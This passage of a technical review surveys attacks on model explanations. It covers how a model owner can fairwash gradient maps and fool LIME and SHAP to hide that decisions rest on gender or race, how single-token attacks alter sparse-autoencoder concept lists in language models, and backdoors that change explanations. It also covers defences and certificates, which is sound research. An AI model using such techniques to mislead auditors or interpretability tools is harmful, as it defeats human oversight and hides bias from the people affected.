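For tiny changes, the plain gradient is exact, and making the explanation more stable makes it less faithful. For changes of one grey level, moderate smoothing improves both stability and faithfulness, but smoothing until the map is constant raises infidelity again. Yeh and colleagues also found that moderate smoothing usually improved both measures. So stability and faithfulness can improve together, but beyond some point more smoothing only removes information. In a network of softplus units and linear layers, the β-smoothed map approaches a constant as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the slope of each unit stops depending on the picture.

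A stable method can still score poorly on faithfulness. Kiourti and colleagues found SmoothGrad the second most stable method and the least faithful. They measured fidelity by replacing groups of pixels with a baseline and checking whether the drop in the model's score matched the pixels' total importance. This favours methods such as integrated gradients, which estimate contributions relative to a baseline, over SmoothGrad, which estimates slopes. Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating these two kinds of explanation separately.

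Lim and colleagues tested maps under attacks on the label. Their own method learns a mask that keeps the class recognisable in many noisy copies of the picture. By rank correlation, its maps were about as stable as those of other methods. But on a measure of whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient and necessary for the class, it scored 0.94 on an ordinary ResNet-50 at the smallest budget, compared with 0.18 for SmoothGrad. The comparison favours their method, because the mask is trained for almost exactly what this score measures, but maps of similar stability still differed greatly in relevance.

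The constant map in the table is partly right, since either half of a picture can raise the score. But it is the same for every picture, so it cannot show why a particular picture got its score. A linear score also has a constant gradient map, and that map is completely faithful. Perfect stability can therefore mean that the network is simple or that the explanation is uninformative, and the only way to find out which is to compare the explanation with the network's behaviour.

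## Explanations and attacks that the gradient account does not cover

Curvature accounts for attacks that alter a gradient map by changing the picture. But many explanations do not use the gradient of the score, and some attackers can change the model instead of the picture. Some of the attacks in these two cases work much like attacks on labels, while others have no equivalent among them.

### Attention weights

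A vision transformer splits an image into patches and combines information from the others into each patch. For a given patch, it computes a matching score $s_i$ for every patch $i$ and turns these scores into attention weights $a_i$ with the softmax function. The weights sum to 1, and people often read them as a map of which patches mattered.

Attention weights are intermediate results of the network, not derivatives. A small perturbation changes them roughly in proportion to their own slopes, just as it changes a score. The attacker therefore needs only first derivatives, and the curvature of the score plays no direct part. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that entropy sets the limit instead:

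$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i.$$

Entropy measures how evenly the attention is spread. It is zero if one patch gets all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\log T$, if all $T$ patches get equal weight. For a picture with 196 patches, the maximum is about 5.28.

If no input can push a layer's entropy below some minimum, the maps before and after an attack must both have at least that much entropy, which limits how far apart they can be. With two patches and no minimum, attention can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy cannot fall below 0.5, the most extreme maps are about (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are only 0.85 apart. If the minimum equals the maximum possible entropy, only the uniform map is left and no attack can change it. This limit is the same for every attack budget, so it doesn't show how far a small perturbation can move the weights.

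The ceiling suggests that a larger learning rate, which steadies gradient maps, may make attention less stable. A larger rate leads to larger entries in the matrices that produce the matching scores. The scores can then differ more, so attention can concentrate on fewer patches and the minimum entropy falls.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this on Imagenette with five kinds of attention map. They also trained networks without the normalisation, replacing softmax with a function whose outputs need not sum to 1. The table uses their sensitivity measure from earlier sections, so lower values mean steadier maps.

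| Attention map | Softmax, ordinary training | Softmax, larger learning rate | No normalisation, ordinary training | No normalisation, larger learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout (traced through the layers) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow (another way of tracing) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
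| Combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| *Average entropy* | 5.26 | 5.03 | 4.66 | 4.22 |

With softmax, the larger learning rate lowered the entropy, improved none of the maps, and made three of them much less stable. A gradient penalty had a similar effect. Adversarial training made most of the maps slightly more stable and brought the entropy even closer to its maximum, which fits the theory.

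The test without normalisation supports the theory less clearly. The larger learning rate now helped two maps noticeably and a third slightly, but it made the map that includes gradients worse. The improvements appeared only with GELU, not with similar activation functions such as softplus. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that removing the normalisation is necessary but not sufficient. Removing it is also a poor remedy on its own, since four of the five maps remained more sensitive than in the ordinary softmax network.

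That ordinary network's attention was stable, but it was also nearly uniform and did little to single out any patch. Its average entropy of 5.26 is almost the maximum. Dividing the matching scores by a large number would make any softmax attention map more stable, but Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the result would be diffuse and uninformative.

Attacks on attention closely resemble attacks on labels, because attention weights and class probabilities both come from a softmax, and first derivatives describe how both respond to small input changes. The entropy limit does not account for changes in rank. A tiny change can flip a label when the top two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and it can likewise swap the ranks of two patches with nearly equal attention weights. A heat map that stretches the weights over its full colour range will show the swap.

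### Changing the model and keeping its labels

An attacker who owns the model can change its explanations by altering the model instead of the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that must explain its loan decisions and wants to hide that they depend on gender. The paper shows that the bank can change the explanations without changing any of the decisions.

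The linear case contains the main idea. Suppose that all realistic inputs lie on a plane, so that every one of them satisfies $v \cdot x = b$ for some fixed vector $v$ perpendicular to the plane. The owner starts from the score $S(x) = w \cdot x + c$ and adds a term that is zero everywhere on the plane:

$$\tilde{S}(x) = w \cdot x + c + \lambda\,(v \cdot x - b), \qquad \nabla \tilde{S} = w + \lambda v.$$

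Every realistic input keeps its score and label, but the gradient gains $\lambda v$, where the owner can choose any $\lambda$. If the data satisfy several such equations, the owner can add one term for each and set the gradient freely in all perpendicular directions.

In Anders and colleagues' example, the score is 0.9 times gender (1 for men, −1 for women) plus 0.1 times income. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes always equal 0.4 times income, so $v = (0, 0.4, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The bank chooses $\lambda = 1000$.

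| Slope of the score | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |

Gender supplied 90% of the original map and now supplies less than 0.1%. Its slope has not changed, but the other two slopes are now far larger. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the trick either. For a man with an income of 1 in the example's units, gradient times input gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes, which add up to the correct score of 1. A simpler test would expose the bank, because changing only the gender on an application still moves the score by 1.8.

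Anders and colleagues prove a more general result for data that lie on a smooth curved surface with $d$ dimensions in a space with $D$. For any target map, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the data and whose gradient map nearly matches the target. The average squared error per entry is at most $d/D$ when the maps are scaled so that no entry is larger than ½. If natural pictures of a class have about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, this bound is 0.00013 for an ImageNet photograph.

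The theorem does not guarantee that a particular kind of network can represent the second classifier, so Anders and colleagues also trained manipulated networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network to match the original's outputs and to produce a map in the shape of the number 42. The new maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 is the maximum, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The manipulation also worked on test images. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps under three methods, namely gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

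### Why training leaves part of the gradient free

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model. Training by gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the model's error:

$$\Delta w = \sum_i r_i\, x_i, \qquad v \cdot \Delta w = \sum_i r_i\, (v \cdot x_i) = 0 \quad \text{if } b = 0.$$

Fitting the data does not change the weights' component along $v$, because the model's outputs on the training examples do not depend on it. The component therefore keeps its random initial value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. Anders and colleagues suggest that such leftover randomness makes ordinary gradient maps noisy.

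The same free component also creates adversarial examples. Before the manipulation, the man with a score of 1 was 1.1 units away from rejection. Afterwards he is only 0.0009 units away, because a small error in his tax figure moves his data point off the plane, and the factor of 1000 amplifies that error.

This can happen without anyone tampering with the model. If a linear classifier for ImageNet-sized pictures starts from random weights of variance $1/n$, and the pictures vary in only a few dozen directions, training leaves almost all of the initial weight vector unchanged. As in the background section, changing each value by one grey level can then shift the score by about 1.2.

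Randomness left over from initialization cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Two networks initialized differently at random would have unrelated leftover components, so a perturbation that exploited only these components would not transfer between the networks, but real perturbations often do. Random components also would not carry information about real classes, yet Ilyas and colleagues trained accurate classifiers on adversarial examples with the attacker's labels.

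Anders and colleagues propose removing the free part from the map. They project the gradient onto the plane, which subtracts its component along $v$. Both loan models then have the map (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), in which gender again dominates. In theory, any two models that agree on the data have the same projected map, so an owner who keeps the outputs fixed cannot change it.

In practice, one has to estimate the directions in which the data vary. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through each picture's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10 they had to train a separate network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect ImageNet to be harder. When they trained networks specifically to manipulate the projected maps, they were much less successful than before.

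Attackers can also change a model so that it gives wrong labels. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves whenever a chosen pattern appears in the input. Baniecki and Biecek list three versions that involve explanations: the pattern can change only the explanation, change both the label and the explanation, or change the label while the explanation still looks normal. The bank's manipulation, by contrast, gives no realistic input a wrong label. Wrong labels would lower the model's accuracy on a test set, but a manipulated explanation can't be detected this way because there is no test set of correct maps.

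### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP do not need a gradient at all. Both fit a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the model's answers on altered copies $x'$ of the input $x$:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{x'} \pi(x')\,\big(f(x') - g(x')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\pi(x')$ weights the copies, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. LIME sets $\pi$ and $\Omega$ by rules of thumb, typically giving more weight to copies close to $x$. The common version of SHAP replaces some features with typical values from other data and sets the weights so that the result approximates the shares from game theory.

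LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because many of the altered copies they test don't resemble real data. An altered loan application might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can be biased on every real case and still get harmless-looking explanations, because it can behave differently on unrealistic copies. The experiments used models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, with data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants.

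Slack and colleagues' attack is closer to the bank's manipulation than to the attacks on gradient maps, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as an extension of the latter. In both cases, the owner changes how the model behaves on inputs that do not occur in practice. The bank altered slopes that lead away from the data, while Slack and colleagues relied on the model's answers at some distance from the data. A bound on curvature therefore does not protect against Slack and colleagues' attack. Checking pairs of realistic records that differ only in race or gender could reveal the bias, and defences that Baniecki and Biecek survey choose the altered copies more carefully.

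### Certified explanations

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a stated kind will succeed. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, provide one for a classifier that takes a vote. The classifier shows a base model many random subsets of an input, for example 10 words from a 50-word review, and hides the other words. Each subset yields a vote for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. The importance of word $i$ for the winning label $c$ is

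$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\Pr\big(\text{the subset votes for } c \,\big|\, \text{it contains word } i\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of words. The votes already exist, so the explanation costs almost no extra computation. The values add up to the winning label's share of the vote.

The guarantee applies to an attacker who changes a few words to flip the label and wants the explanation to hide them. In the 50-word review, a single altered word appears in only 20% of the subsets, and the attacker cannot influence the votes from the rest. If the original vote was 55% positive and 45% negative, a quarter of the subsets containing the altered word must switch from positive to negative to bring the negative share to 50%. If the negative votes were evenly spread over the words beforehand, about 70% of the votes from subsets containing the altered word are now negative, compared with about 50% for every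 other word. The altered word therefore ranks first in the explanation for the new label.

Real votes are less evenly spread, so the theorem gives a minimum number of altered words that must appear among the most important ones. This minimum depends on the original lead and on how important each word already was. Because the classifier can only sample subsets, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, which was 99% in the experiments. On three text datasets, the guaranteed share of altered words rose when the explanation listed more words and fell when the attacker could change more words.

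Boopathy and colleagues had similarly argued that flipping a label must change the maps, but an attacker could spread that change thinly over thousands of pixels. Limiting the number of altered features prevents this. It also makes the certificate useless against the usual attack on a photograph, which changes every pixel slightly.

According to Wang and Jia, their guarantee is the first against attacks that change the label but preserve the explanation. They write that earlier certificates, including *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), mostly concern attacks that keep the label but change the map. Their own certificate does not cover those attacks. It also applies only to voting classifiers of this kind, and because it takes the base model as given, it does not protect against an owner who has manipulated the model.

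### Lists of concepts inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder turns a language model's internal state into a list of active concepts. At each layer, the language model represents a text as a vector of activations $h$. The autoencoder is a separate small network that converts $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

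The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate each remaining entry, called a feature, and give it a name such as a topic or a tone.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an attacker can alter this list by replacing one token (a word or part of a word) or adding one at the end. They distinguished four scenarios.

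| | Many features at once | One chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| No target text | Make the list as different as possible from the original | Switch on one of the weakest features or switch off one of the strongest |
| Unrelated target text | Make the list resemble that of the target text | Switch a feature to the state it has for the target text |

Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, using autoencoders with between 16,000 and 131,000 features. For each combination of language model, autoencoder and dataset, they used 200 pairs of texts whose lists initially had little in common.

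The main results are for the larger Gemma model and prompts that ask for something harmful. Without a target, the attack left only 20% to 30% of the original top features in place. With a target, one token nearly doubled the overlap with the top features of an unrelated, harmless prompt. Attacks on individually chosen features succeeded for more than 60% of them, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. They consistently failed to switch on the weakest features, probably because many of those never become active for any text. Results for the other models and datasets were similar.

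Ordinary rewording also changed some of the top features. When Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the top features remained, but none of the individually chosen features changed state. Part of the drop in overlap may come from features near the cut-off swapping ranks, as it may for the top pixels of a gradient map under random noise.

### Did the language model itself change?

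The attack on concepts is a true explanation attack only if the language model's own state stays much the same. To check this, Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to detect one broad property from the activations, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a headline was about business. After the attacks, the rate at which these classifiers missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models' one-line summaries of the texts sometimes changed, but they rarely mentioned the added token.

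This shows that the list of concepts can change a great deal while the broad topic stays the same, but it does not rule out large changes in the activations. A classifier that detects one yes-or-no property can stay correct while thousands of other directions change. To explain why the untargeted attack works better in deeper layers, Li and colleagues suggest that small changes to the input can cause disproportionate changes in the activations there. If so, the new list may partly be an accurate description of a new internal state.

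A changed token is also visible to a reader. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, yet Li and colleagues assume that texts a few tokens apart have similar meanings. Their formula places no condition on the model's answer, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues required the label to stay the same.

This attack works more like an attack on labels than one on gradient maps. A feature switches on when a weighted sum of activations crosses a threshold, much as a label flips when one score overtakes another, and no second derivative is involved. In a common design called TopK, only the $k$ strongest features remain active, so a feature can switch off because another has grown stronger. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points to this cut-off as a reason why paraphrases can change which features are active.

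*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers another possible explanation for such instability. It argues that many negative findings arise because people expect one feature per concept, while a language model may arrange related meanings along a curved surface that several features cover in patches. A small step along the surface could swap one feature for its neighbour while hardly changing the meaning. This would fit the synonym results better than it would fit the targeted attacks, which made a text's list resemble an unrelated text's list.

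Autoencoders are also unstable in a second way that involves no attacker. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that two training runs on the same language model are likely to produce different features, and proposes design changes that reduce the problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features which reappear from run to run carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while the others have little individual effect. If attackers mostly switched the features that do not reappear, the damage to an explanation would be smaller than the overlap suggests, but Li and colleagues did not separate the two kinds.

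Li and colleagues suggest using the attacks to filter out unreliable features, and they do not see their results as a reason to reject sparse autoencoders. Another option is to change how the autoencoder is trained. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, randomly replace tokens during training so that the autoencoder relies less on words that merely tend to occur together. They report better results on unfamiliar kinds of text, which is a different test from a deliberate attack. Autoencoders may also protect the language model's outputs. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction made several models harder to manipulate into harmful answers.
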